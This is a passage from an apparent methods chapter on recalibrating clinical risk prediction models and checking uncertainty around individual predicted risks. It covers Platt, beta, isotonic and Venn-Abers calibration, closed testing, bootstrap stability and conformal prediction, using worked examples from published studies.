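Updating only the intercept takes relatively little data because it means estimating a single number. The standard error of that estimate is roughly 1/√(N × event rate × (1 − event rate)), or slightly more when patients' risks vary widely. At an event rate of 10%, the standard error is 0.33 with 100 patients and 0.15 with 500. An error of 0.33 makes the odds about 40% too high or 28% too low. On average, the update improves the intercept only if the intercept's real error is larger than this standard error. Model A's intercept is −0.20 with a standard error of 0.18, so updating the intercept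 alone would hardly be worthwhile.

Booth and colleagues describe a similar method for survival models, which they call temporal recalibration. The analyst estimates the predictors' effects from all patients, then re-estimates only the baseline hazard (how risk develops over time in a reference patient) from recent follow-up. In the colon cancer example, re-estimating the baseline hazard from 2002 to 2004 follow-up reduced the overestimation of ten-year risk. The method needs no new patients, but it assumes the predictors' effects have stayed the same.

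### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature T:

logit(q) = L / T

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each predicted risk by a temperature T, which the analyst chooses to give the lowest log score in the recalibration sample. A temperature above 1 pulls risks toward 50%, and one below 1 pushes them toward 0% or 100%. The method is common for neural networks, but it suits clinical models poorly because it cannot correct the average risk separately. For model A, the best T is 1.43. Because most patients have risks below 50%, this raises the expected number of events from 76 to 80, although only 70 occurred.

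Some models come with a preset temperature. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* traces much of TabICLv2's poor calibration to its default temperature of 0.9, which turns a risk of 10% into 8% and a risk of 3% into 2.1%. In simulations with a true event rate of 3% and 3,000 development patients, the model's average predicted risk was about 2.4%. At an event rate of 10%, also with 3,000 patients, raising the temperature to 1.0 removed about half of TabICLv2's average calibration error. Lowering TabPFN-3.5's temperature from 1.0 to 0.9 made that model worse. A team should therefore check a model's preset temperature before recalibrating it.

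### Logistic recalibration

Logistic recalibration changes both the average risk and the spread:

logit(q) = a + b × L

The analyst regresses the outcome on L and uses the fitted line as the new prediction. Model A's line has an intercept of about −0.30 and a slope of about 0.65. A predicted risk of 85% has a logit of 1.73, so the new logit is −0.30 + 0.65 × 1.73 = 0.83, which is a risk of 70%. If the original model is a logistic regression, the team can build in the correction by multiplying the model's intercept and every coefficient by 0.65, then subtracting 0.30 from the intercept.

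Recalibration lowers Model A's ICI from 0.07 to about 0.004 and its Brier score from 0.191 to 0.184. Group 4's predicted risk drops from 55% to 46%, so a doctor with a 50% treatment threshold would no longer treat that group. Net benefit at that threshold rises from 0.06 to 0.08.

Machine learning papers call this method Platt scaling. John Platt devised it to turn the scores of support vector machines into probabilities. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015) describes a refinement that Platt recommended. The analyst codes the outcome as (n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + 2) for patients with the event and 1/(n₀ + 2) for patients without it, instead of 1 and 0, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of patients in the two groups. In model A's sample these values are 0.986 and 0.008, and the recalibrated risks always lie between them.

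*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) notes that scikit-learn applies Platt scaling to the predicted probability instead of the logit. No choice of a and b then leaves correct risks unchanged, so this version can distort a model that was already well calibrated.

Logistic recalibration typically fails when the calibration curve bends. All five of model D's predicted risks are wrong, but recalibration would leave them unchanged because the model already has a slope of 1.00 and an intercept of 0.

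### Beta calibration

Beta calibration allows one kind of bend by treating the two ends of the scale differently:

logit(q) = a × ln(p) − b × ln(1 − p) + c

Beta calibration fits a logistic regression of the observed outcome on ln(p) and −ln(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability. The two predictors have coefficients a and b, and the regression gives the recalibrated probability q. If a equals b, the method is the same as logistic recalibration. If either coefficient is negative, the analyst drops that term and refits, because otherwise q could fall as p rises.

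For model D, the first coefficient is negative. Without that term, b is about 4.0 and c about −2.6, and the risks change from 5%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 55% to 8%, 23%, 28%, 53% and 63%. The ECE falls from 0.08 to 0.04, but the curve still doesn't fit well, because the event rates in the last two groups are 45% and 70%. With a dataset as small as the Pima data, the extra parameter can also make the function fit chance variation in the recalibration sample.

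Berta and colleagues compared recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. Across their three sets of experiments with binary outcomes, the best methods on average were beta calibration and logistic recalibration on the logit, with or without a squared term. Recalibration hardly helped older types of model on tabular data. The best methods beat the alternatives in about 60% of comparisons, and leaving the predictions unchanged did so in about 50%. Each experiment used recalibration and test data from the same dataset, so these results don't show how well the methods repair a model moved to a different hospital.

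### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression, described earlier for CORP diagrams, can also recalibrate a model. The analyst runs the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm on the recalibration sample and replaces each patient's predicted risk with the event rate of the block that risk falls in. The method can fit almost any rising curve, and in model A's patients it reproduces the five event rates exactly.

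That flexibility requires a lot of data, because each step is an event rate estimated from only the patients in it. If model A's true event rates were those in the table, recalibrating it on new samples of 200 patients would leave an average error due to chance of about 3 percentage points with logistic recalibration and about 5 with isotonic regression. Isotonic regression can overfit more with most other models, because they give nearly every patient a different risk, while model A has only five groups.

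Isotonic regression also often gives patients at the ends of the scale a risk of exactly 0% or 100%. If even one patient with a risk of 0% has the event, the log score is infinite. Vovk and colleagues fitted six kinds of model to 4,000 records from a standard machine learning dataset and recalibrated them on 1,000 more. After isotonic regression, all six had an infinite log score on the remaining records.

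### Venn-Abers prediction

Venn-Abers prediction runs isotonic regression twice for each new patient:

1. Add the new patient to the recalibration sample as if they did not have the event, fit isotonic regression, and read off the patient's risk, p₀.
2. Add the patient as if they did have the event, refit, and read off p₁.
3. Report the range from p₀ to p₁, or combine the two into a single risk: q = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

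In model A's lowest group, 4 of 40 patients had the event. A new patient in that group gets p₀ = 4/41 (9.8%), p₁ = 5/41 (12.2%) and a combined risk of 11.9%. Small samples give much wider ranges. With the ten patients from the binning example, a new patient with a predicted risk of 15% would get a range from 0% to 33% and a combined risk of 25%.

*Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) introduced the method after other researchers had found that isotonic regression sometimes gives poorly calibrated risks. Unlike isotonic regression, the method guarantees that the probability fitted with the patient's actual outcome is perfectly calibrated, if the new patient comes from the same population as the recalibration sample. But nobody knows beforehand whether that probability will be p₀ or p₁, and the guarantee does not cover the combined risk. The range between p₀ and p₁ is also not guaranteed to contain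 the patient's own true risk. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that this range narrows toward a single value as the recalibration sample grows.

The evidence on how well Venn-Abers works is mixed. In the test with 1,000 recalibration records, Vovk and colleagues found that its combined risk had a better log score than Platt scaling for all six models. In Berta and colleagues' much larger comparison, Venn-Abers did well on images but barely improved on the original risks in tabular data, which are closer to most clinical datasets.

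### Which methods keep the ranking

An intercept update and temperature scaling always preserve the order of patients' risks. So does logistic recalibration if b is positive, and so does beta calibration if neither a nor b is negative and at least one is positive. These functions are all strictly increasing, so model A's AUC-ROC stays at 0.755. A negative slope in logistic recalibration would reverse the ranking. Higher predicted risks would then have gone with fewer events, and the team should look for an error in the data or the model before going further.

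Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two patients, but it can give them the same probability. In the ten-patient example, each of the two patients with the event originally ranks above four of the eight without it, so the AUC-ROC is 0.50. Isotonic regression gives 0% to the four lowest patients and 33% to the other six. Each patient with the event still ranks above four patients without it but now ties with the other four, so the AUC-ROC rises to 0.75. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the new ROC curve is the convex hull of the old one, the tightest outline around it without dents. The AUC-ROC therefore cannot fall in the patients used for the fit, but it can fall in new patients, because a tie discards any real difference in risk between the tied patients. Venn-Abers prediction also produces a step function and can create ties.

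### Testing the recalibrated model

After logistic recalibration, model A has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 in its 200 patients, but only because the correction was fitted to those same patients.

The correction is quite uncertain because it treats model A's original slope as exactly 0.65, when the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.87. If the true slope is 0.87, the recalibrated model has a slope of 0.87/0.65, or about 1.34, and its predicted risks are not extreme enough. If the true slope is 0.42, the recalibrated slope is 0.42/0.65, or about 0.65, and the predicted risks are still too extreme.

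The team therefore needs outcomes from patients it did not use for recalibration. If it cannot spare any, it can cross-validate a and b within the recalibration sample and then fit the final correction to the whole sample.

Berta and colleagues recommend judging recalibration by the change in Brier score on test patients. Recalibration only transforms the predicted risk, so it can't add information that separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones, and any improvement in the expected score must come from better calibration. Judging by the ECE alone would also favor a correction that gave every patient the overall event rate, as model E does.

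### A diabetes screening system

*DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens hospital patients for their risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year. A language model fine-tuned on one hospital's records estimates the risk. Before recalibration, the average predicted risk was 0.213, but only about 0.060 of patients developed diabetes, so the O/E ratio was about 0.28.

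Shueh and colleagues used Platt scaling and obtained a slope of 1.0049 and an intercept of −1.5693. Because the slope is so close to 1, the recalibration changed almost nothing but the intercept, which divided everyone's odds by about 4.8. A raw risk of 50% became 17%. The slope also means that the raw risks were too high rather than too spread out, although the paper calls them overconfident. Undersampling or class weights can inflate risks uniformly in this way.

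The average predicted risk fell to 0.060. The system divides patients into three tiers, and the averages in each tier also agree well with the outcomes:

| Tier | Recalibrated risk | Patients | Average predicted risk | Developed diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5.6% or more | 1,619 | 11.5% | 11.7% |
| Medium | 3.5% to 5.6% | 1,184 | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| Low | Below 3.5% | 2,179 | 2.4% | 2.2% |

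This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The table covers all 4,982 held-out patients, and the team appears to have used half of them as the validation set for fitting the correction. The high tier also combines everyone from 5.6% upward, so errors among the highest risks could cancel out.

The correction did not change the ranking of patients, so the AUC-ROC stayed at 0.737. About 48 of the 300 patients who developed diabetes were in the low tier, and changing the intercept could not rank them above patients with higher raw risks. On the separate test set of 2,491 patients, the Brier score was 0.054. Giving every patient a risk of 6% would score about 0.056, so the system separates patients only modestly even when the average risk is correct. The team has not yet checked whether the risks are equally well calibrated for men and women. If the raw risks were too high by different amounts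 for men and women, a single intercept would leave the risks too high for one sex and too low for the other.

### How much local data recalibration needs

Ebrahim compared foundation models with FLIC, a penalized logistic regression, and also recalibrated the models on local samples of 100 and 500 patients. Recalibration helped most when the event rate had changed. In data from the International Stroke Trial, 80% of the UK patients used for development had died or depended on others for care after six months, compared with 55% of patients in other countries. Every model greatly overestimated the risk in those countries, regardless of how many patients it was developed on.

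Logistic recalibration on 500 local patients reduced the ICI from 0.20–0.22 to 0.014–0.023. In a second dataset, on deaths from sepsis, the event rate rose from 4.9% in the development patients to 19% in the test patients. Recalibration reduced the ICI there from 0.12–0.14 to 0.025–0.033. Recalibrating on 100 patients helped less. Even after recalibration on 500 patients, the EDGE test detected remaining miscalibration in 37% to 100% of repetitions across the outcomes studied.

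Recalibration did much less good in the simulations, where the local patients came from the same population as the development patients:

| Development patients | Local patients | Effect of logistic recalibration on the true ICI |
|---|---|---|
| 200, event rate 3% | 500 | Large improvement where the model was poor: FLIC from 0.019 to 0.008 |
| 500 | 500 | Little change or a slight improvement |
| 500 | 100 | Worse: TabPFN-3.5 from 0.015 to 0.035 at an event rate of 10% |
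| 3,000 | 500 | Worse by 0.004 to 0.011 for FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 |

At an event rate of 10%, a sample of 100 patients contains only about ten events, too few to estimate an intercept and a slope reliably. When the model was developed on 3,000 patients, its predictions already had a fairly accurate average and spread, and recalibration replaced these with estimates from only 500 patients. Isotonic regression did worst with both 100 and 500 local patients.

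Ebrahim also tried a rule that recalibrated a model if the Cox test rejected it, and raised a warning if EDGE still rejected it afterward. About 87% of the warnings were correct. But of the models recalibrated without a later warning, only about half were adequately calibrated. The absence of a warning is therefore not good evidence that recalibration has worked.

### Closed testing

A team with enough data can also refit every coefficient, which statisticians call model revision. This can correct the effects of individual predictors, but it discards what the original data showed about them and can overfit. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, offer a way to choose between revision and smaller updates. The team refits the model to the new patients and uses likelihood ratio tests to ask whether the revised model fits significantly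 better than simpler versions. For a model with m coefficients besides the intercept, the steps are:

1. Compare the revised model with the original, using m + 1 degrees of freedom. If it is not significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare it with the intercept update, using m degrees of freedom. If it is not significantly better, update only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with logistic recalibration, using m − 1 degrees of freedom. If it is not significantly better, use logistic recalibration. If it is, use the revised model.

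Every step uses the same significance level, usually 5%. In simulations where the original model was correct, the procedure selected an unnecessary update in 5% to 8% of samples, with the higher rates in small samples.

Vergouwe and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm. The developers had used clinical patients, 20% of whom had indolent cancer. Vergouwe and colleagues tested the model on 278 men whose cancer was found by screening, 49% of whom had indolent cancer. The slope was 1.01 and the intercept 2.58, so the predicted odds were about 13 times too low. Step 1 rejected the original model (P < 0.001), but revising the model was not significantly better than a new intercept alone (P = 0.40). Revision would have caused overfitting, with a slope of 0.86 after bootstrap correction.

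The procedure selected revision for a model predicting death after brain injury, tested on 822 patients, because the effects of individual predictors had changed. Revision improved the AUC-ROC only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.85. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* extends the procedure to outcomes with more than two categories.

Closed testing does not always prevent overfitting. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, updated a model of death within a year of a lung transplant 24 times, once for each three-month group of patients. Each group had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. They tested every updated model on the next group:

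| Strategy | Brier score | Calibration slope | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.603 |
| Update the intercept | 0.113 | 0.76 | 0.605 |
| Logistic recalibration | 0.113 | 0.77 | 0.601 |
| Closed testing | 0.116 | 0.12 | 0.575 |
| Revise the model | 0.118 | 0.02 | 0.570 |

Closed testing changed the model 12 times, and five of those changes were full revisions that estimated 15 numbers from about 60 deaths. A significant test shows that the old coefficients fit the new patients poorly, but the new ones may not predict any better. When Schnellinger and colleagues used six months of patients for each update, the calibration slope with closed testing improved to 0.75, but simple recalibration still had a slightly better Brier score.

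### What recalibration cannot repair

All six methods give patients with the same predicted risk the same new risk, so they cannot correct subgroup errors that cancel out. In the earlier example of strong calibration, the older non-smokers and younger smokers would both keep a predicted risk of 25%, although their event rates were 12.5% and 37.5%. To separate them, the team would have to recalibrate by subgroup, as Barda and colleagues did, or refit the model with an interaction between age and smoking. Either change can alter how patients rank by risk, because it changes predicted risks by different amounts in different groups.

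Recalibration also cannot make up for a missing predictor. If a new blood marker separates high-risk from low-risk patients much better than the existing predictors, the team needs to extend the model to include it.

Recalibration also carries any errors in the outcome data into the model. For example, if a dataset records only diagnosed diabetes, the recalibrated model will predict the probability of being diagnosed with diabetes rather than of having it.

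### Choosing what to do

*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, says that simple recalibration is often enough when the new patients differ little from the development patients, and that larger differences may call for revision. The evidence above suggests a more specific order of decisions, once the team has ruled out problems with outcome definitions, follow-up and treatment:

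1. **Leave the model alone** if the confidence intervals for the O/E ratio and the slope lie within limits the team set beforehand. Also leave it alone if the apparent error could easily be chance and the model comes from several thousand patients in the same population.
2. **Update the intercept** if the average risk is clearly wrong but the slope is close to 1, as in the prostate cancer and diabetes screening examples.
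3. **Refit the intercept and slope** if the slope is also clearly wrong. Ebrahim recommends at least 500 local patients. Rare events require more, since 500 patients with an event rate of 3% include only about 15 events.
4. **Try beta calibration or a spline** if the calibration curve still bends and the sample contains enough events to show that the bend is real. Isotonic regression needs more data still.
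5. **Revise or rebuild the model** if the predictors' effects have changed, large subgroups have errors in opposite directions, or the ranking is too poor to be useful. This needs about as many patients as developing a new model.

Model A belongs at step 3. Its average predicted risk could be right, but the interval for its slope excludes 1, and changing the slope as well as the intercept improves the fit significantly (P = 0.003). The sample has 200 patients, fewer than the recommended 500, but its event rate of 35% gives 70 events, compared with 50 events among 500 patients at a rate of 10%.

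## Checking the interval around one patient's risk

Even a well-calibrated model only estimates each patient's risk, and some tools, such as CRASH, add an interval to show how far off the estimate might be. A 95% interval should contain the patient's true risk, which here means the event rate among all patients in the population with the same predictor values. Nobody observes that rate, so checking the interval is harder than checking the estimate.

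### How to calculate a risk interval

In a logistic regression, a patient's logit is the intercept plus each predictor value multiplied by its coefficient. The coefficients come from a limited sample, so they contain errors. A covariance matrix lists the variances of these errors and the covariances between them. For a model with intercept a and one predictor x with coefficient b, the variance of a patient's logit L is:

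Var(L) = Var(a) + x² × Var(b) + 2x × Cov(a, b)

The square root of this variance is the standard error of the logit. The interval is L ± 1.96 standard errors, with both limits converted back to risks. Suppose a patient has a predicted risk of 0.30 and a standard error of 0.25. The logit is −0.85, so the limits are −1.34 and −0.36, which correspond to risks of 0.21 and 0.41.

Bootstrapping works for any kind of model. The analyst repeats the whole modeling process on perhaps 1,000 resampled copies of the development data, applies each new model to the patient, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the risks as the limits of a 95% interval. This interval accounts for predictor selection, unlike one based on the covariance matrix of the final model. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) cites early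 work in which bootstrap intervals were markedly wider than those based on the final model alone.

In a Bayesian analysis, the software produces thousands of sets of coefficients that are plausible given the data and the analyst's prior assumptions. Each set, called a posterior draw, gives a predicted risk for the patient, and the interval spans the middle 95% of these risks.

Lasso and ridge regression shrink coefficients toward zero, and the resulting bias is a problem for all such intervals. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* warns that confidence intervals mean little when the estimates are strongly biased, and that most software omits standard errors for these methods by design. If shrinkage moves a patient's logit by one standard error, for example, a 95% interval contains the true value only 83% of the time.

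Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, express the same uncertainty as a number of patients. They ask how many patients with identical predictor values would give an event rate as precise as the model's estimate. For a predicted risk p, this is approximately:

Effective sample size = 1 / (SE² × p × (1 − p))

For the patient with a risk of 0.30, the effective sample size is 76, so the estimate is about as precise as an event rate observed in 76 identical patients. Barreñada and colleagues suggest possibly withholding a prediction if the effective sample size is below 10. At a risk of 0.30, a value of 10 would give an interval from 0.10 to 0.62. Both the effective sample size and the interval are valid only if the model is correct.

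### What the interval leaves out

A risk interval built in any of these ways accounts for chance in which patients were in the development data. It usually omits several other sources of error:

- The model may have the wrong form. In the earlier example of age and smoking, more data would narrow the interval around the predicted 25% until it excluded both groups' event rates, 12.5% and 37.5%.
- Another team might have chosen different predictors, a different algorithm or a different way of handling missing values.
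- Another hospital may measure the predictors or define the outcome differently.
- The patient may come from a population with a different level of risk. The prostate cancer model's odds were about 13 times too low in men whose cancer was found by screening, and no interval based on its development data could have revealed that.

In the ovarian cancer experiment described earlier, Barreñada and colleagues combined 33 modeling choices, six ways of defining or completing the data, and three hospitals, for 594 combinations. For each combination, they drew 100 training samples at each of three sample sizes, which produced 59,400 models per size. They also classified each woman by whether her predicted risk was at least 10%, a common threshold for specialized surgery, and counted how often a model's classification differed from the majority's.

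| What varied | Training patients | Average 95% range for one woman | Models disagreeing with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sample | 400 | 22 percentage points | 6% |
| Only the sample | 10,000 | 4 percentage points | 1% |
| Everything | 400 | not given here | 12% |
| Everything | 10,000 | 39 percentage points | 11% |

A larger sample almost removed the uncertainty that a standard interval measures but barely reduced the rest of the uncertainty. For one woman, the risks from models trained on 10,000 patients spanned 99 percentage points. The size of these ranges depends on which alternatives the researchers included, and they weighted all 594 equally. They think their results are more likely to be too low than too high, partly because they never changed the six predictors.

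### Why counting outcomes does not measure coverage

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value when researchers repeat the whole process, including drawing a new development sample. It is a property of the method. A single interval either contains the patient's true risk or does not, and researchers cannot tell which from the patient's outcome, because the outcome is 0 or 1 while the true risk is usually somewhere in between.

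95% intervals for patients' risks are meant to contain the true risks, so they can't be checked by counting how many outcomes, each 0 or 1, fall inside them. Suppose 100 patients each have a true risk of 0.30 and an interval from 0.21 to 0.41. Every interval contains the true risk, but none contains 0 or 1, so the count gives a coverage of 0%. A method that gave every patient an interval from 0 to 1 would have 100% coverage, even though its intervals would be useless.

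Counting how often outcomes fall inside their intervals makes sense for prediction intervals, which are meant to contain the outcome itself. *AI-based prediction of dengue incidence using climatic, environmental, and socio-demographic factors* applies this check to monthly numbers of dengue cases. The observed numbers fell within the 95% intervals 91% of the time, so the intervals were slightly too narrow. The check doesn't work for an interval around a single patient's risk, such as 0.21 to 0.41, because the patient's outcome is either 0 or 1 and cannot fall inside it.

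### Simulating patients whose true risks are known

In a simulation, the analyst sets the true risks and can therefore measure coverage directly:

1. Choose a formula for the true risk and use it to generate a development sample.
2. Build the model and calculate an interval for each patient in a large separate group.
3. Record which intervals contain the patient's true risk.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times with new development samples, and calculate coverage for each patient as well as on average.

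If the method is sound, a patient's measured coverage over 1,000 repetitions should usually be between 93.6% and 96.4%. The average across patients can mislead on its own, because it would be 95% even if coverage were 97% for nine-tenths of patients and 77% for the rest, who might be those with unusual characteristics.

Riley and Collins used a similar design to measure how much predicted risks vary. They simulated patients with one real predictor and ten noise predictors, and fitted 1,000 lasso models at each sample size. With 100 development patients, the predicted risk for one person whose true risk was about 50% ranged from 14% to 85%. With 5,000, predictions for such a person still varied by about 10 percentage points either way. At the recommended minimum for this example, 385 patients, the calibration curves were fairly stable but individual predictions were very unstable.

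Invented predictors may be simpler than real ones, so a more realistic check keeps real patients' characteristics. The analyst fits a model to a large real dataset, treats its predicted risks as the truth, and simulates new outcomes from them. A patient with a risk of 20% has the event in about 20% of the simulations. The analyst then rebuilds the model on samples of these patients and counts how often each patient's interval contains the assumed risk. If the analyst simulates the outcomes from a more complex model than the one being tested, such as one with interactions, the check shows how much coverage falls when the model has the wrong form.

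van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues (2025), in *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage*, did something similar for blood pressure without simulating outcomes. They fitted a regression to 21,570 people and used its very precise predictions as the benchmark. They then fitted models to 400 small subsets of 100, 200 or 320 people and measured how often the 95% intervals contained the benchmark prediction. Few clinical datasets are large enough for this, and even then the benchmark is only as good as the large model.

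### Comparing bootstrap models

A team can also examine the stability of its own model without knowing any true risks. Riley and Collins recommend these steps:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size as the development data.
2. Repeat every step of the modeling process on it.
3. Use the new model to predict the risk of every original patient.
4. Do this at least 200 times, and plot each patient's new predictions against the original one.

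In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) applied the method to GUSTO, a public dataset of heart attack patients. They developed a lasso model to predict death within 30 days, first using all the patients and then using a random sample of 500.

| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2,851 | 35 |
| AUC-ROC of the original model | 0.80 | 0.82 |
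| Bootstrap predictions for a patient at 20% | 15% to 25% | about 0% to 80% |
| Average difference from the original prediction | 0.3 percentage points | 2.3 percentage points |
| Average difference for the least stable patient | 2.7 percentage points | 14 percentage points |

The smaller model has the higher AUC-ROC, so a team that checked only discrimination would see no problem. Its AUC-ROC was also fairly stable, at 0.77 to 0.82 in 95% of the bootstrap models. Calibration curves can be similarly reassuring even when the intervals for some individuals run from about 0 to 1. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* describes this pattern in models developed on 456 patients, where the curves looked quite stable.

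The average difference also depends on the modelling method. In 752 GUSTO patients, Riley and Collins found an average difference of 4.7 percentage points for a random forest with default settings and 1.9 points for one with shallower trees. Setting aside 300 of the 752 patients to recalibrate the shallower forest raised its average difference to 4.5 points, because fewer patients remained for fitting the forest and the recalibration was imprecise.

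Instability matters most when it could change a decision. In *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, a child with a predicted risk of 20% had bootstrap predictions from 10% to 30%. The whole range was above the 8% threshold for high risk, so the instability did not change the child's classification.

Bootstrapping shows how much predictions vary when a model is refitted, but it cannot detect an error that every refitted model shares. Model E gave each of the 200 constructed patients a risk of 35%, and refitting it on bootstrap samples would give a range of about 28% to 42% for everyone. If the event rates in the five groups are the true risks, that range contains the true risk only for the 40 patients in the group at 30%.

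### Using groups of real patients

An analyst can detect some wrong intervals by comparing them with the event rate in a group of validation patients. Suppose 400 patients have intervals close to 21% to 41%, and 200 of them have the event. The 95% confidence interval for their event rate is 45% to 55%. If all their true risks were 41% or less, the average could not be that high, so many of the intervals must be wrong. If 120 have the event instead, the event rate is 30%, which agrees with the intervals. However, every interval could still be wrong, because half the patients could have a true risk of 10% and the other half 50%.

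The confidence band around a calibration curve can also replace the original risk interval. In the breast cancer validation described earlier, patients with a predicted risk of 20% had an estimated event rate between about 25% and 45%, which suggests that the model underestimates their risk. Riley and colleagues propose telling a new patient with a predicted risk of 80% that between about 78 and 100 of every 100 similar patients will have a recurrence. That range describes the long-run rate. If the rate were 78%, the number of recurrences among 100 actual patients would usually be between about 70 and 86.

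This kind of band applies to everyone with the same predicted risk, whatever their other characteristics. Separate curves by age or sex make the band more specific, but also wider, because each group has fewer patients.

### What intervals can guarantee without assumptions

The interval from 0.21 to 0.41 depends on the model having the right form. Barber calculated how wide intervals must be to be valid however risk depends on the predictors, if no exact combination of predictor values ever recurs. When everyone has the same true risk t, the average width of such a 95% interval is at least 1 − 0.05/(2t) for t between 5% and 50%, and at least t/0.10 for t below 5%.

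| Everyone's true risk | Minimum average width of a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 percentage points |
| 5% | 50 percentage points |
| 10% | 75 percentage points |
| 30% | 92 percentage points |
| 50% | 95 percentage points |

These minimums hold for any number of patients because we cannot tell from outcomes whether everyone has the same risk or some people are certain to have the event, as in the earlier example of the two rain records. Barber also constructed intervals that approach the minimum in large samples when the risks can be estimated accurately, so a better statistical method could not improve on them much.

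Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, considered an easier target, the event rate among patients with the same predicted risk. They proved that a similar limit applies if the model can predict any risk within some range, as logistic regression can. Any method that guarantees 95% coverage for every possible population produces intervals that average at least 45 percentage points wide in some population, even with unlimited data.

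Logistic recalibration, temperature scaling and beta calibration give different new risks to patients with different original risks, so they never create groups large enough to estimate an event rate without further assumptions. They therefore cannot guarantee good calibration for every model and population, but they can still work well in practice. Logistic recalibration and beta calibration did best in the large comparison by Berta and colleagues, though their success depends on whether the true calibration curve has roughly the shape they assume.

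Dividing patients into a fixed number of bins avoids the limit, because each bin's event rate becomes more precise as patients accumulate. Gupta and colleagues give a margin of error that holds for all B bins at once with 95% confidence:

Margin = √(2V × ln(60B) / n) + 3 × ln(60B) / n

Here n is the number of patients in the bin and V is their event rate times one minus that rate. With five bins, 1,000 patients per bin and an event rate of 30%, the margin is about 7 percentage points. With 40 patients per bin, it is 67 points, which is too wide to be useful. Exact binomial intervals are much narrower in small bins and need no extra assumptions if the analyst fixes the bins beforehand.

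The binned interval is valid whatever the shape of the calibration curve, but only if new patients come from the same population. It describes the average risk in a bin, which may be far from the risk of a particular patient in that bin.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction guarantees something about the outcome instead of the risk. It gives each patient a set of possible outcomes, which contains the actual outcome for at least 95% of new patients on average. The guarantee holds for any model, even a badly calibrated one, if the new patients come from the same population as a calibration sample that was not used to fit the model. A common version works like this:

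1. For each patient in the calibration sample, calculate a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
2. Multiply the number of patients plus one by 0.95 and round up. With 200 patients, this gives 191, so the cutoff is the 191st smallest score.
3. For a new patient, calculate the score that each outcome would have, and include every outcome whose score does not exceed the cutoff.

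Using model B and its 200 patients as the calibration sample gives a cutoff of 0.80. For a new patient at 10%, an event would score 0.90, so the set contains only "no event". At 20%, 30%, 45% and 70%, both outcomes score 0.80 or less, so the set contains both. So four-fifths of patients like these would learn only that they may or may not have the event, even though model B gives them risks ranging from 20% to 70%.

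A better model might not make these sets smaller. Barber points out that when outcomes are hard to predict, a set with both outcomes is often the only valid one, even for someone who knows every patient's true risk. If everyone's risk is 50%, any valid 95% method must give at least 90% of patients a set with both outcomes.

Lowering the guarantee to 80% makes the sets smaller, but the cutoff falls to 0.55, and patients at 10%, 20% and 30% risk all get "no event". A doctor who treats patients whose risk is 25% or higher can't tell from these sets which patients are at 30%.

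The guarantee also holds only on average over all patients. Among model B's 200 patients, the 95% sets contain the actual outcome for 196. The other four are all in the lowest-risk group, and they are the only patients in that group who had the event. When a diagnosis is usually clear, a set containing both outcomes could be a useful prompt for another test. But a calibrated probability is more informative for a decision that depends on the size of the risk.

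### Model uncertainty in a validation study

Uncertainty in a model's coefficients affects both individual predicted risks and the model's measured performance, but the usual validation intervals omit this uncertainty because they are calculated with the model held fixed. Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose including it by treating the model as one result of a development process that would have produced different coefficients from another sample.

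For a performance measure Q, such as the calibration slope, they divide the total variance into two parts:

Total variance = variance of Q between plausible models + average variance of Q from the validation sample

Calculating the two parts takes four steps:

1. Draw a set of coefficients from the distribution given by the estimates and their covariance matrix.
2. Use these coefficients to predict the validation patients' risks, then calculate Q and its usual sampling variance.
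3. Repeat thousands of times.
4. Take the variance of the Q values as the model part, and the average of the sampling variances as the validation part.

The ICI and C* have no simple formula for their sampling variance, so the analyst also resamples the validation patients once for each set of coefficients. The variance of the resampled values gives the total variance, and the variance of their differences from the original values gives the validation part. Subtracting the validation part from the total leaves the model part.

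Sadatsafavi and colleagues illustrated the method with GUSTO data. They developed a model of death within 30 days on 1,231 patients from a region outside the US, 99 of whom died, and validated it on 1,717 patients from a US region, 95 of whom died. The model had six predictors: age, location of the heart attack, severity of heart failure, previous heart attack, blood pressure and pulse. The team used ridge regression to limit overfitting and drew 5,000 sets of coefficients. In the table, net benefit means the gain over the better of treating everyone and treating no one.

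| Measure | Estimate | Usual 95% interval | Interval including model uncertainty | Model's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.046 | 0.038 to 0.054 | 0.037 to 0.055 | 12% |
| Log score | 0.182 | 0.158 to 0.207 | 0.154 to 0.210 | 18% |
| Net benefit, 10% threshold | 0.015 | 0.006 to 0.024 | 0.005 to 0.025 | 26% |
| AUC-ROC | 0.78 | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.84 | 36% |
| O/E ratio | 0.76 | 0.63 to 0.92 | 0.56 to 1.02 | 57% |
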